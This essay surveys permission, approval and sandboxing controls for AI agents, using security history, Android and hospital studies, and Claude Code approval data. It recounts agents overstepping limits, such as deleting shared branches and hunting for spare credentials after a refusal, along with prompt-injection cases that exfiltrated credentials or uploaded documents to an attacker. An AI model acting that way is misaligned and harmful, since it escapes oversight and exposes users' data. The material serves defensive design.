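# Permission and Justification Mechanisms for Controlling the Actions of AI Agents

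## Permitting actions instead of forbidding them

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, which are programs that read files, send messages, spend money or change other systems. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run commands on a developer's computer; other agents retrieve records, write reports and make purchases for a user. These actions have effects that outlast the conversation, so whoever deploys an agent needs a way to decide which actions may run. One kind of control forbids particular actions and allows all others. Another refuses every action unless someone has explicitly permitted it or the agent supplies evidence that a checker can verify. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which set out eight design principles for secure computers, credits E. Glaser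 with suggesting in 1965 that permitting actions is preferable to forbidding them.

### From a request to a tool call

A language model only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and gives its arguments. An ordinary program around the model reads the request, runs the operation and adds the result to the model's input. This cycle repeats until the task ends. The user supplies a goal and the model picks the steps. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that in conventional software, programmers fix the sequence of calls in the code.

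Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident that shows how far an agent's steps can drift from the user's goal. A user told an agent to "clean up old branches." In git, a system for tracking versions of code, a branch is a named line of work. Some branches exist only on the programmer's own machine, and others are on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local ones.

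An enforcement point is a component outside the agent that checks each action before the server carries it out and can stop it. It has to sit outside the agent because a model's check on itself is least reliable when the model's judgement has gone wrong. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it takes more initiative than the user would approve, it misjudges what an action will affect, someone has planted instructions in text the agent reads, or it pursues a goal of its own. Stopping the action works in all four cases, even if nobody knows which one applies.

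Permission checks can run in the program that dispatches tool calls, in the browser, in the operating system or in the service that receives the request. Where a check runs determines what information is available to it. A check on tool calls can use the user's instructions but may miss what a script does once it is running. A check on a git server catches every deletion on that server, however the agent made it, but has no record of what the user asked for.

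### The argument for default deny

A blocklist forbids specific actions and allows all others. An allowlist permits only the actions on it, following the rule of default deny, under which an action is refused unless something explicitly permits it. Products often combine the two lists. *One Goal, Many Commands* (2026) describes coding agents that check the blocklist first and pass any command that matches neither list to an evaluator, typically the user.

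The case for default deny has three premises.

1. Nobody can list every dangerous action in advance.
2. When a blocklist omits a dangerous action, the action runs. The control fails open.
3. When an allowlist omits a harmless action, the action does not run. The control fails closed.

It follows that some dangerous actions will get past any blocklist, while gaps in an allowlist only stop the agent from doing useful work. Writers who recommend allowlists on this basis also assume, usually without saying so, that wrongly running a dangerous action does more harm than wrongly refusing a harmless one. This is easy to accept for deletions on a shared server but not for reading a public web page, where the argument is weaker.

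In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005), the security engineer Marcus Ranum argued that it was absurd to maintain a list of harmful programs instead of a list of legitimate ones. A typical antivirus package of the time recognised more than 75,000 viruses, and the number grew by hundreds a month, while he had about 30 legitimate programs on his machine. Blocklists are difficult to use with agents mainly because an agent can produce the same effect in many ways. If a blocklist names git's delete command, an agent may still get the same result through the hosting service's web interface or a script. It can do this without bad intent, since looking for another way is an ordinary part of problem-solving. More generally, Saltzer and Schroeder described preventing all unauthorised use as a negative requirement. To show that a system meets it, one would have to show that its designers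 had anticipated every possible threat.

The other two premises come from the principle they call fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." An error in a permission mechanism tends to refuse someone who should have access, and that person complains, whereas an error in an exclusion mechanism, such as a blocklist, tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Errors in a blocklist are therefore likely to last longer, and they also do more harm.

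An allowlist entry that is too broad admits dangerous actions without any warning, just as a gap in a blocklist does, and users of coding agents do write such entries. A refusal also does not always reach a person, because it goes to the agent first and the agent may try something else. Blocking one action therefore protects little if the agent has other ways to get the same result. Anthropic describes an agent that met an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials without asking.

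### Work that nobody can list in advance

One objection is that open-ended work defeats an allowlist too. Managers told Ranum that their networks were too complicated for anyone to know every program in use. He replied that a chief technology officer without even a vague idea of what the technology is doing cannot plan for capacity or disasters either. His reply is fair for a company's software, which changes slowly, but weaker for agents. As Zhou and Zhang observe, the plan is often incomplete when the user hands over authority, because the agent discovers what it needs by looking at intermediate results. For example, a user who asks an agent to delete old branches may not know which branches exist.

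Under default deny, someone with the authority must permit each action before it runs, but they can do this in stages and don't need a complete list at the outset. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising limited exploration first, letting the agent form a plan from what it learns, and treating any wider access as a separate request. For the branches, the user would let the agent read the list on the server, with the date and author of each branch's last change, and the agent would come back with the names of those it proposes to delete. Those names would remove much of the ambiguity in "old" and "branches".

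They also distinguish choices within a grant from changes to it. Suppose the user has permitted the agent to delete branches that she created and whose work is already part of the main version. The server's records can show which branches qualify. A note in a file requesting the deletion of a colleague's branch is a proposal to widen the grant, and it gains no authority from the agent having read it.

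They also propose that the agent first look for a plan that would do the job well enough using only the permissions it already has. Formally, the plan π should satisfy A(π) ⊆ G, where A(π) is the set of permissions π needs and G is the set the agent holds. The agent should ask for more permissions, settle for a reduced result or seek clarification only if it finds no such plan. An agent that can meet the request by deleting local branches would then never ask for permissions on the server.

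These answers only partly resolve the objection. Exploration carries little risk in this example because reading a list of branches is harmless. When a task begins with a search through someone's private mail, the exploration itself is sensitive, and Zhou and Zhang list finding workable plans under limited access as an open problem. The remaining objection is that some legitimate tasks will stall and others will need a person's attention.

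### Permission, approval and justification

An action can earn the right to run in different ways, which differ in who supplies what, and when.

| | Who supplies it | What it consists of | When | For the branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | The user, or the owner of the resource | A rule that allows an operation on a resource under stated conditions | Before the action | "The agent may delete branches that its user created and has already merged" |
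| Approval | A person or a reviewing model | A decision to let one particular action run | After the agent proposes the action and before it runs | The user reads the names and confirms the deletion |
| Justification | The agent | Evidence that the action meets the conditions for running | Together with the action | The agent attaches the server's record of who created each branch and when its work was merged |

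Whoever writes a permission has to anticipate the case before it arises. Approval requires someone competent to give it, who must be paying attention when the agent is about to act. Justification shifts the work to the agent, but someone must already have set the conditions, because the agent's evidence has to show that the action meets some standard.

Asking for a reason before granting access has a precedent in the "prescript", which Saltzer and Schroeder define in their glossary as a rule that one must follow before gaining access. Following the rule creates an occasion for human judgement about the need for access, which discourages abuse. A prescript works on people partly because a person who gives a false reason may have to answer for it later. A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any action without that risk. An agent's explanation therefore counts as a justification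 in the sense used here only if a checker can test it against something the agent did not write.

### Whose authority the agent uses

Besides restricting which actions an agent may run, a system can limit the privileges those actions run with. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege is that every program should operate with the smallest set of privileges its job requires, mainly to limit the damage from accidents. For example, if an agent's credential gives it access only to its user's own branches, it cannot delete colleagues' work even if it misreads an instruction to "clean up".

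Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, and suspicion of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If a user approves one deletion and the system stores the answer for the rest of the session, it will allow later deletions that the user never considered. Saltzer and Schroeder present all eight of their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that departs from one deserves a careful second look.

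Checking every access does not help when the system checks the wrong authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example, which Hardy calls a "nearly true story" with inessential details changed. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler (a program that translates users' code) in a system directory. The compiler recorded statistics about its use in a file there, so the staff gave it a licence to write to files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's licence and allowed the write, so the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

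Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in the system directory, but some users had good reason to write there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too. Like other blocklists, this one would need updating whenever a new sensitive file appeared, which meant altering the compiler. Hardy concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, and could not indicate which one it was relying on for a given write. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two.

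A program in this position is called a confused deputy. It holds authority for one purpose, and someone tricks it into using that authority for another. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) trace the weakness to ambient authority, which they define as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user." They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens for anyone entitled to enter. The compiler presented only a file name, and the licence took effect without anyone invoking it.

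Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that names a resource and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and each user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not get the compiler to open it, because a name alone would not grant access. Miller and colleagues caution that removing ambient authority makes it possible to write programs that resist confusion but does not guarantee it, since a program that tries every capability it holds until one works is again at risk. The agent that searched for spare credentials after a refusal was doing much the same.

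The branch deletion is not yet a case of a confused deputy, because no outsider was involved. Prompt injection, which is text written to redirect an agent and placed in material it reads, would make it one. The Record gives the example of a CV with hidden text that instructs a screening system to approve the candidate. Similarly, one of the old branches could contain a file stating that the branch for the next release is obsolete and should also be deleted. An agent that followed this instruction would be using the user's credential to delete a branch named by an outsider, as in the Tymshare case.

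Capabilities solve the problem less neatly for language models. Once the compiler had two capabilities, its code could specify which to use for each purpose, but a language model receives instructions and data as one body of text. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that training a model to tell them apart, or marking the data for it, imposes a distinction on a technology that does not inherently make it. The centre calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy." According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the centre advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of hoping for a fix, and considering doing without a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable. Capabilities still help if something other than the model keeps them apart. An enforcement point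 can block the deletion of the release branch even when planted text has led the model to attempt it, and the research system CaMeL attaches capabilities to the data itself.

### Three questions for any control

Permission mechanisms differ in who decides and on what evidence. A rule written a month ago, a user looking at a permission prompt and a second model reading the transcript can each stop an agent from deleting old branches, but each decision is based on different information. The rule's author never saw the request. The user knows what she meant by "old" but may not recognise the branch names.

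Saltzer and Schroeder noted that when a mechanism is logically sound, attackers turn to indirect ways around it, such as searching for an error in its implementation, and that nobody can reliably estimate how long the search will take. A system can also allow more than the user permitted, even without an attacker. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send one summary to one person, and the system turns this into a credential for sending mail. The mail service then checks the credential correctly but would deliver any message to anyone. Where researchers have tested a control, its false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through.

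A control creates friction, meaning interruptions, delay and configuration work, and it can also block legitimate work. Two measures of the blocked work are the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless actions that a check blocks, and coverage, which is the share of legitimate tasks that the permitted actions suffice to complete. These problems affect safety as well as convenience, because a user who finds the prompts or rules too much trouble can switch them off. Saltzer and Schroeder included "psychological acceptability" among their principles because people apply a protection correctly only when it is easy to use, and because someone who has to translate what he wants protected into an unfamiliar notation will make mistakes.

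## Phone permissions and emergency access to hospital records

Large numbers of people already use systems that rely on permissions or stated reasons. Android, Google's phone operating system, lets an app read messages or use the camera only if the app has permission. Many hospitals restrict patient records in a similar way but let staff override a refusal by giving a reason. These systems control ordinary software and people, so experience with them is only a partial guide to controlling AI agents.

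### How Android enforces a permission

*Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) described the permission system in Android 2.2, which had 134 permissions in three levels. Normal permissions covered actions that could annoy users but not harm them, such as changing the wallpaper. Dangerous permissions covered actions that could cost money or reveal private information, such as sending text messages or reading the contact list. Android granted the highest level, which included permission to delete other apps, almost entirely to software that came with the phone. Developers listed the permissions an app needed in a file packaged with it. Android showed this list to the user at installation, and the user could accept all of it or cancel.

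Android treats every app as potentially buggy or malicious. Each app runs under its own low-privilege account and can open only its own files by default. To do something that affects the whole phone, an app calls a library, which passes the request to a system process that checks the app's permission. The library can't enforce the permission itself because it runs inside the app's process, and the app can bypass it by sending the request straight to the system process. An agent's enforcement point has to be outside the agent for much the same reason.

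Android 2.2, however, checked permissions at many places in the system code instead of at a single point. Wherever its programmers forgot to call the permission checker, any app could perform the operation. Complete mediation therefore depended on many separate pieces of code being correct.

### Apps that ask for more than they use

Least privilege on Android relied on developers requesting only the permissions their apps needed. To check whether they did, Felt and colleagues built Stowaway, a tool that finds the system operations a compiled app can call, looks up the permissions those operations require, and compares them with the permissions the app requests. Google's documentation gave the required permissions for only 78 operations, so the researchers had to build the lookup table themselves. They modified Android to log every permission check, ran automated tests on 85% of the operations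 Android offers to apps, and found permission requirements for 1,259 of them. They also found six errors in the documentation.

The researchers collected 940 apps and checked 40 of them by hand. Stowaway had flagged 42 unnecessary permissions in 18 of the 40 apps. The manual review confirmed 39 of these, in 17 apps, so about 7% of the tool's warnings were false. Among the other 900 apps, Stowaway flagged 323, or 35.8%. Some apps choose which operation to call only while they are running, and the tool could not always follow such calls. Among the 795 apps where this was not a problem, it flagged 32.7%, or about 30% after allowing for false warnings. The researchers did not measure how many unnecessary permissions Stowaway missed.

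Of the apps among those 795 that requested unnecessary permissions, 56% had only one and 94% had four or fewer. Felt and colleagues concluded from this that developers were trying to request the right permissions. Many had misunderstood how the system worked. When an app opens the phone's own camera app to take a picture, only the camera app needs the camera permission, yet 81% of the apps with an unnecessary camera permission were opening the camera app in this way. Other developers confused permissions with similar names, copied wrong advice from message boards or forgot to remove a permission they had used for testing. Developers also had a reason to request permissions before they needed them, because Android would not automatically install an update that requested more permissions than the previous version.

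People who configure agents face the same temptation to grant too much, because a broad grant saves them from having to widen it later. They can't check for unnecessary permissions the way Stowaway did, though, because a compiled app already contains its calls, while an agent's calls don't exist until the model writes them. The best they can do is compare the permissions with records of earlier tasks. An unnecessary permission is probably also more dangerous when an agent holds it. In an app it usually goes unused unless someone exploits a bug, but an agent may use any permission it holds if planted text, or its own search for a workaround, leads it to. Permissions are easier to tailor for agents, however, because they can change from task to task, whereas an app developer writes a single list for all users.

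### Whether users read the request

At the time Google did not review apps before offering them, so the installation screen was the user's main protection. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, studied whether it worked. They surveyed 308 Android users recruited through advertisements inside apps, and observed and interviewed another 25 in person.

In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at the permissions when they last installed an app. People tend to exaggerate their concern for security, so the researchers also watched what users did. They introduced themselves as computer science students, without mentioning security, and asked each participant to install an app for finding shopping coupons. Of the 24 participants whose attention they could assess, four looked at the permissions. Ten knew that the page listed permissions but did not look, and the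 other ten did not know the list was there.

Understanding was also poor. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. The marking was strict, requiring every correct option and no wrong one, and about half of all answers included at least one correct option. But interview participants did little better when explaining the permissions of an app they already used, describing 39% correctly on average. When asked whether that app could send text messages without their knowledge, nine of the 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing, and eleven believed that an app without permission to send texts could do so.

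Those eleven had trouble with default deny because an allowlist shows only what is permitted, and the reader has to infer the rest. To conclude that an app cannot send messages, a user has to know that Android has a separate permission for sending them and that none of the permissions on the screen lets the app send them. One participant with some experience writing Android apps got this wrong because he didn't know how finely the permissions were divided. Someone reviewing an agent's allowlist has the same problem unless she knows every tool and what each can do.

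Some users paid less attention to permission warnings because they saw them so often. About 90% of apps displayed at least one, and three of the ten participants who knew about the permission list but ignored it said they used to read it. Another participant had stopped worrying about the location permission because so many of her apps requested it. Felt and colleagues recommended hiding permissions that carried no clear risk and describing the others by what could go wrong. They advised against letting users grant permissions one at a time until users understood them better, because more choices would not give more control to people who didn't know what the choices meant.

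The screen did help some people. Five of the 25 interviewees could describe specific times they had rejected an app because of its permissions, although two of those five understood permissions very badly. The researchers suggested that a small number of attentive users might protect everyone else by writing reviews, which 22 of the 25 read before installing. This can work for an app because thousands of people install the same one. When an agent asks to run a command in someone's private project, usually nobody else sees the request.

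### Asking at the moment of use

Users who grant permissions on an installation screen must decide before they have seen the app do anything. Apple's iOS instead prompted users the first time an app tried to access certain kinds of data, such as location or photos, and Android introduced similar dialogs in version 6.0. Android's designers had originally avoided such dialogs because they feared users would start agreeing to every one. Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues later surveyed 157 users of the new dialogs over six weeks, and noted that most earlier research on phone permissions predated the change.

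*Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) studied how often a phone would have to ask its user for permission. The researchers gave 36 people modified Android phones to use as their main phones for a week. The phones logged every access that required a permission, without prompting the participants, and took occasional screenshots when an app used one of 12 permissions that earlier researchers had judged sensitive enough to need the user's consent.

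The logs contained 27 million requests, or more than 100,000 per person per day. The user had no sign that the app was running in about three quarters of them, and 60% came while the screen was off. Most were harmless checks, such as whether the phone was online, so the researchers narrowed the count to the 12 sensitive permissions and then to requests that actually exposed data or sent a message. That left 5,111 per person per day, or about one every 17 seconds.

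Android's on-screen location icon did not solve the problem either. It appeared when an app used the GPS sensor, but apps usually got the phone's location in other ways, such as from cell towers, nearby Wi-Fi networks or a stored result, so it appeared for only 0.04% of location requests. Users cared whether an app had their location, however it was obtained. A blocklist that names one of an agent's tools has the same weakness, because the agent may be able to do the same thing with another tool.

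At the end of the week, participants looked at screenshots of what they had been doing when an app used a sensitive permission and said whether they would have blocked the request. They would have blocked 149 of 423 requests (35%), and 30 of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one. For 79 of the 149, they objected that the request was unrelated to the app's purpose. "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am," one said. They thought most of the requests they would have allowed were necessary for the app to work. Both judgements depend on the purpose of the access, which the permission's name doesn't describe.

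The 35% figure probably overestimates what people would refuse in practice. Participants were answering a hypothetical question, so refusing had no consequences for them. Wijesekera and colleagues cite AppFence, an earlier system that could withhold data from apps or give them false data, which broke some functions in a third of the apps its developers tested. The sample was also small and was recruited through a single online advertisement. The number of requests is firmer evidence because the phones recorded it directly, and it is too high for asking the user every time to be practical.

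Wijesekera and colleagues also rejected asking users only once. A user might reasonably let an app read her location while she is looking at a map, without expecting it to continue after she puts the phone away. Saltzer and Schroeder saw the same danger in remembered checks. A follow-up paper, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), describes a compromise in which the system grants requests that fit their context, denies those that don't, and asks the user only when it cannot decide. This reduces the number of prompts, but the system needs a reliable way to judge context.

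Users may be better able to judge permission requests from agents than from phone apps. A coding agent usually asks during a task that its user has just set, and the prompt can show the exact command, so the user has much more information than when a weather app makes a request in the background. This advantage shrinks when the agent runs unattended for an hour or asks so often that the user stops reading the prompts. The rates at which developers approve coding agents' requests are better evidence on this than any data from phones.

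### Overriding a refusal in a hospital

When a phone refuses an app's request, the user may lose a feature, but a refusal in a hospital can keep a doctor from seeing a patient's allergies during an emergency. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a doctoral thesis, explains that clinicians need a way around strict access rules because care is often too unpredictable to fit them, and that in a crisis the availability of information comes before privacy. Ferreira, Cruz-Correia and colleagues (2006) encountered this problem with a records system that more than 500 doctors used every day at a university hospital in Portugal.

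The usual solution is break-glass access, named after the pane that people break to reach a fire alarm. When the system refuses a request, the clinician can open the record by stating a reason, which the system logs for an auditor to review later. Almost any reason will open the record, so the patient's protection depends on clinicians expecting that someone will review their access. They have reason to expect this only if overrides are rare enough for auditors to review.

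In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (2006), Røstad and Edsberg analysed the access logs of a hospital whose electronic records system relied heavily on such exceptions. They concluded that staff used overrides too often and too widely across the hospital for them to count as exceptions. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, cites research in Norway which found that 12,298 staff, about 45% of the system's users, had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves.

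The stated reasons did little to help auditors find misuse. Røstad and Edsberg found that an audit was infeasible because the log was enormous and staff had often chosen a reason from a fixed list or written something uninformative. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a master's thesis that simulated two scenarios, similarly found that a large hospital could not audit all its overrides and that checking even a few percent would be a very large job. An employee who looks up a neighbour out of curiosity can also give the same reason as a colleague who is treating that neighbour.

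Informative reasons did show where the ordinary rules failed to match the hospital's work. If nurses on one ward override a refusal every morning to prepare for the same procedure, the hospital can give them permission to open the records they need. The remaining overrides would be fewer and easier to examine.

Norwegian guidance instead bases access on decisions about care. Under the model in *Fact sheet 14 Access control*, a clinician can open a record only if someone has decided to provide care to that patient and the record shows the decision. Her role determines which decisions she may make or carry out, but does not by itself give her access to the record. The simulation thesis predicted that this model would make auditing easier and save the time staff spend unblocking information they need. An equivalent for agents would tie each permission to a task the user has set.

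An agent with a break-glass option would probably start using it routinely even sooner than hospital staff did, because it does not have to answer for its reasons later as a clinician does. But agents seldom need the option, since most software tasks can wait until a person is available. A designer can therefore leave the refusal in place.

Auditing may also be less of an obstacle with AI agents. Hospitals didn't have enough people to read their logs, but another model could read every reason an agent gives and flag those that are vague or inconsistent. It would still need independent records to detect false reasons, and it would detect them only after the agent had acted.

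### Reasons that a rule can check

Customers who store data on Google Cloud, Google's service for renting computing and storage, can encrypt it so that it is unreadable without a key. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications*, a customer can set a policy that approves or denies each request for the key based on a code for the reason behind the request.

Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* defines the possible codes. One covers customers using their own accounts to access their own data, and operations that follow from this access, such as logging. Others cover customer-requested support, Google-initiated reviews and third-party requests for data. If a customer permitted only the first code, the key manager would not use the key for a request made under the code for a Google review, and the data would stay unreadable.

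Google's system improves on break-glass access because different reason codes produce different outcomes, and a rule decides before anyone can read the data. The codes alone do not explain the improvement, since hospital staff also picked reasons from fixed lists, and auditors learned little from the resulting entries. Google Cloud's *View and act on justifications* similarly distinguishes justifications in its audit logs, which serve only as a record, from those sent to an external key manager, which can use them to approve or deny a request.

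However, the rule checks only the code, not the actual reason behind it, so the customer has to trust Google to attach the right code. Some partner companies run key managers outside Google Cloud, so Google doesn't make the decision, but it still supplies the code.

The codes can at least reflect facts that the person requesting access might prefer to leave out. A modified version of the customer-access code applies when a request looks like the customer's own but some further condition holds, such as a Google administrator having reset the root-access account. A customer worried that someone has taken over the account could refuse requests with this code and still accept ordinary ones. Hospital staff could omit awkward facts because they wrote or selected their own reasons.

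Google Cloud warns that denying requests can make services unavailable or limit the help its support staff can give, depending on the reason code. Customers can avoid these problems by permitting every request. Thales' *Managing Google EKM Endpoint Policies*, which covers an older version of the company's key manager, describes a default policy that allowed all clients and all supported reasons, including the code for an unspecified reason, so no request could be refused because of its reason until the customer changed the policy.

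For agents, each code would have to stand for something a checker can confirm. A git server can confirm that a branch's work is already in the main version, but no server can confirm that the user "wants the project tidied up." Google's task is also easier because a short list covers the circumstances in which anyone requests a key, while agents act for an open-ended variety of reasons. Some conditions will fit into codes, and others will need a different kind of evidence. With proof-carrying code, a program arrives with a formal proof that the recipient's computer checks before running it. The recipient doesn't have to trust whoever supplied the program, but someone must still state precisely what the proof has to establish.

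## Approval prompts in coding agents

Claude Code originally relied on its users' approval to stop dangerous actions. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the agent could read files freely but needed approval to change a file, use the network or run a shell command. Anthropic thought this would work because the average user was a developer who could read such commands. Within weeks it saw approval fatigue, in which people who face many prompts pay less attention to each one.

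### Rules and prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code checks tool calls against three kinds of rule. An allow rule lets a call run without asking, an ask rule makes Claude Code ask the user for approval, and a deny rule blocks the call. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A narrow allow rule therefore does not override a broader deny or ask rule. If a company denies every command for Amazon's cloud service, for example, a developer cannot make an exception for the command that lists stored files. The program around the model enforces these rules, so the user's instructions can change what the agent attempts but not what it is allowed to do.

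In Anthropic's Manual mode, a shell command that matches no rule triggers a prompt, unless it is on a built-in list of read-only commands. The prompt shows the command with a short description, such as "Run the test suite". The user can approve the command once, approve it and stop further prompts for similar commands, or refuse. If the user refuses with a comment, the agent continues with the comment as guidance.

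When a user approves a shell command and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves the permission as an allow rule in a settings file, and the rule applies to later sessions in the same project. Claude Code offers this option only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow. For file edits, the permission lasts only until the session ends.

Claude Code's shell rules match the text of a command, with an asterisk standing for any text. The tool splits a chain of commands into its parts and requires permission for each, so an agent cannot attach a forbidden command to a permitted one. But a rule that denies commands beginning with "git push" misses a push that has an option between the two words. Anthropic says such a rule covers the form of the command the agent usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program."

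### What people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people review these prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a custom test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm.

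The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. The table shows how the decisions overlapped.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
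| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The people added little to the automated check, since they caught only 6 of the 116 commands that it allowed.

Testers also did worse later in a session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but some of the decline could reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether it assigned the timing at random, and if hasty testers got through more prompts, they may have been more likely to see the command late.

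Anthropic ran the study on its own product and published it when announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers had none of their own code to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage, so a developer working on her own project would probably be more careful. On the other hand, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and a real agent's mistakes are often harder to spot. The experiment also counted only decisions about dangerous commands, so it did not measure a false positive rate for either the testers or auto mode. Even if developers caught three times as many of the planted commands as these testers did, they would have approved more than half.

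Independent survey evidence suggests that developers are also inattentive outside test environments. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Most respondents worried about leaked secrets and unsafe commands, but those who knew of past incidents did not report approving actions more carefully. The 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than the others for six of the seven types of action. These rates are self-reported, so the true rates may be higher.

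Users who read approval prompts carefully can still make poor decisions if the prompts omit important information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and identified uninformative prompts as a factor in 31. These prompts showed the command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts could show whether the user could undo the action. A useful prompt for deleting old branches would list them and show which ones contain work that exists nowhere else.

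### Rules that allow almost anything

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts; it earlier reported 93%. The 97% rate alone does not show that users are careless. Most commands are harmless, and if 3% of them deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. The planted commands are better evidence because the correct response to them was known.

Many users have set up rules to reduce the number of prompts they see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters. If both figures are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote an allow rule wrote one of these two kinds.

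An interpreter, such as Python or Node, is a program that runs other programs directly from their source text. An allow rule for Python matches any command that starts with "python", including one that runs a script the agent has just written. That script can delete files, read stored passwords, send data over the network or start other programs, so the rule permits almost everything the user's own account can do. A script can also bypass the user's other rules. If she has told Claude Code to ask before deleting a branch, a Python script can still delete it without a prompt, because the command that runs the script need not contain the words that the ask rule matches.

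Anthropic's documentation describes the same problem with tools that run whatever command follows their name, and recommends a separate rule for each command passed to them. Auto mode ignores the broad allow rules it recognises, because they would let the commands Anthropic calls "most capable of causing damage" bypass the reviewing model. The company acknowledges that its list of such rules is incomplete.

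Users can also turn the prompts off altogether, and 25% of interactive sessions start that way. Anthropic advises doing this only in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, but does not report how many of these sessions run in one. In the study of file incidents, automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the 290 reports. Some of those users had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. The reports describe how incidents happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because users don't report sessions without incidents.

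Some users who approve actions automatically still supervise the agent by interrupting it. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users auto-approve roughly twice as often as new ones but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting can stop an agent that is drifting away from its task over many steps, but it is less useful against a single irreversible command, which may finish before the user has read it.

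### Plans and single actions

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. But a plan also gives users more to disagree with, and they may reject one for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance. Still, people evidently read plans, which describe the work in terms they care about and appear before they have answered dozens of other questions.

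A plan could therefore be a better place to ask about permissions, provided that the system then enforces the plan. If a user approves "delete the local branches already merged into the main version", the system has to check that each branch fits that description before the agent deletes it. Without such a check, the agent can still depart from the plan the user approved.

### Sandboxing

Anthropic first addressed approval fatigue with a sandbox, which limits the files, processes and network addresses the agent can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how the operating system prevents shell commands, and any programs they start, from changing files outside the current project. Network traffic has to pass through a program outside the sandbox that allows connections only to approved addresses. Claude Code asks the user for approval only when the agent tries to go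 beyond these limits.

The sandbox's file and network limits depend on each other. If an agent could reach any address, planted instructions could make it send private files to an outsider. If it could change any file, it could escape from the sandbox and then reach the network. The operating system enforces both limits, so they also apply to any script the agent runs.

In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. At that rate, a user would do about six times as much work before reaching fifty prompts, the point after which the testers caught little. However, the figure covers only the company's own staff and doesn't measure whether sandboxing reduced harm.

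A sandbox can also work when the user has been deceived. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher sent an Anthropic employee a prompt that looked like ordinary task instructions but also told the agent to copy cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. A check based on the user's wishes would not have flagged the request, because the user had typed it herself. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have prevented this.

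A sandbox's limits have to be narrow enough to prevent misuse of the addresses it allows. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, needs Anthropic's servers to function, so their address was on its allowlist. An outside researcher showed that a planted file could give the agent an attacker's account key and get it to upload the user's documents to the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox let the upload through because the address was allowed. Anthropic now says that allowlisting an address grants access to every function reachable there, and the sandbox now accepts only requests that carry its own session's token.

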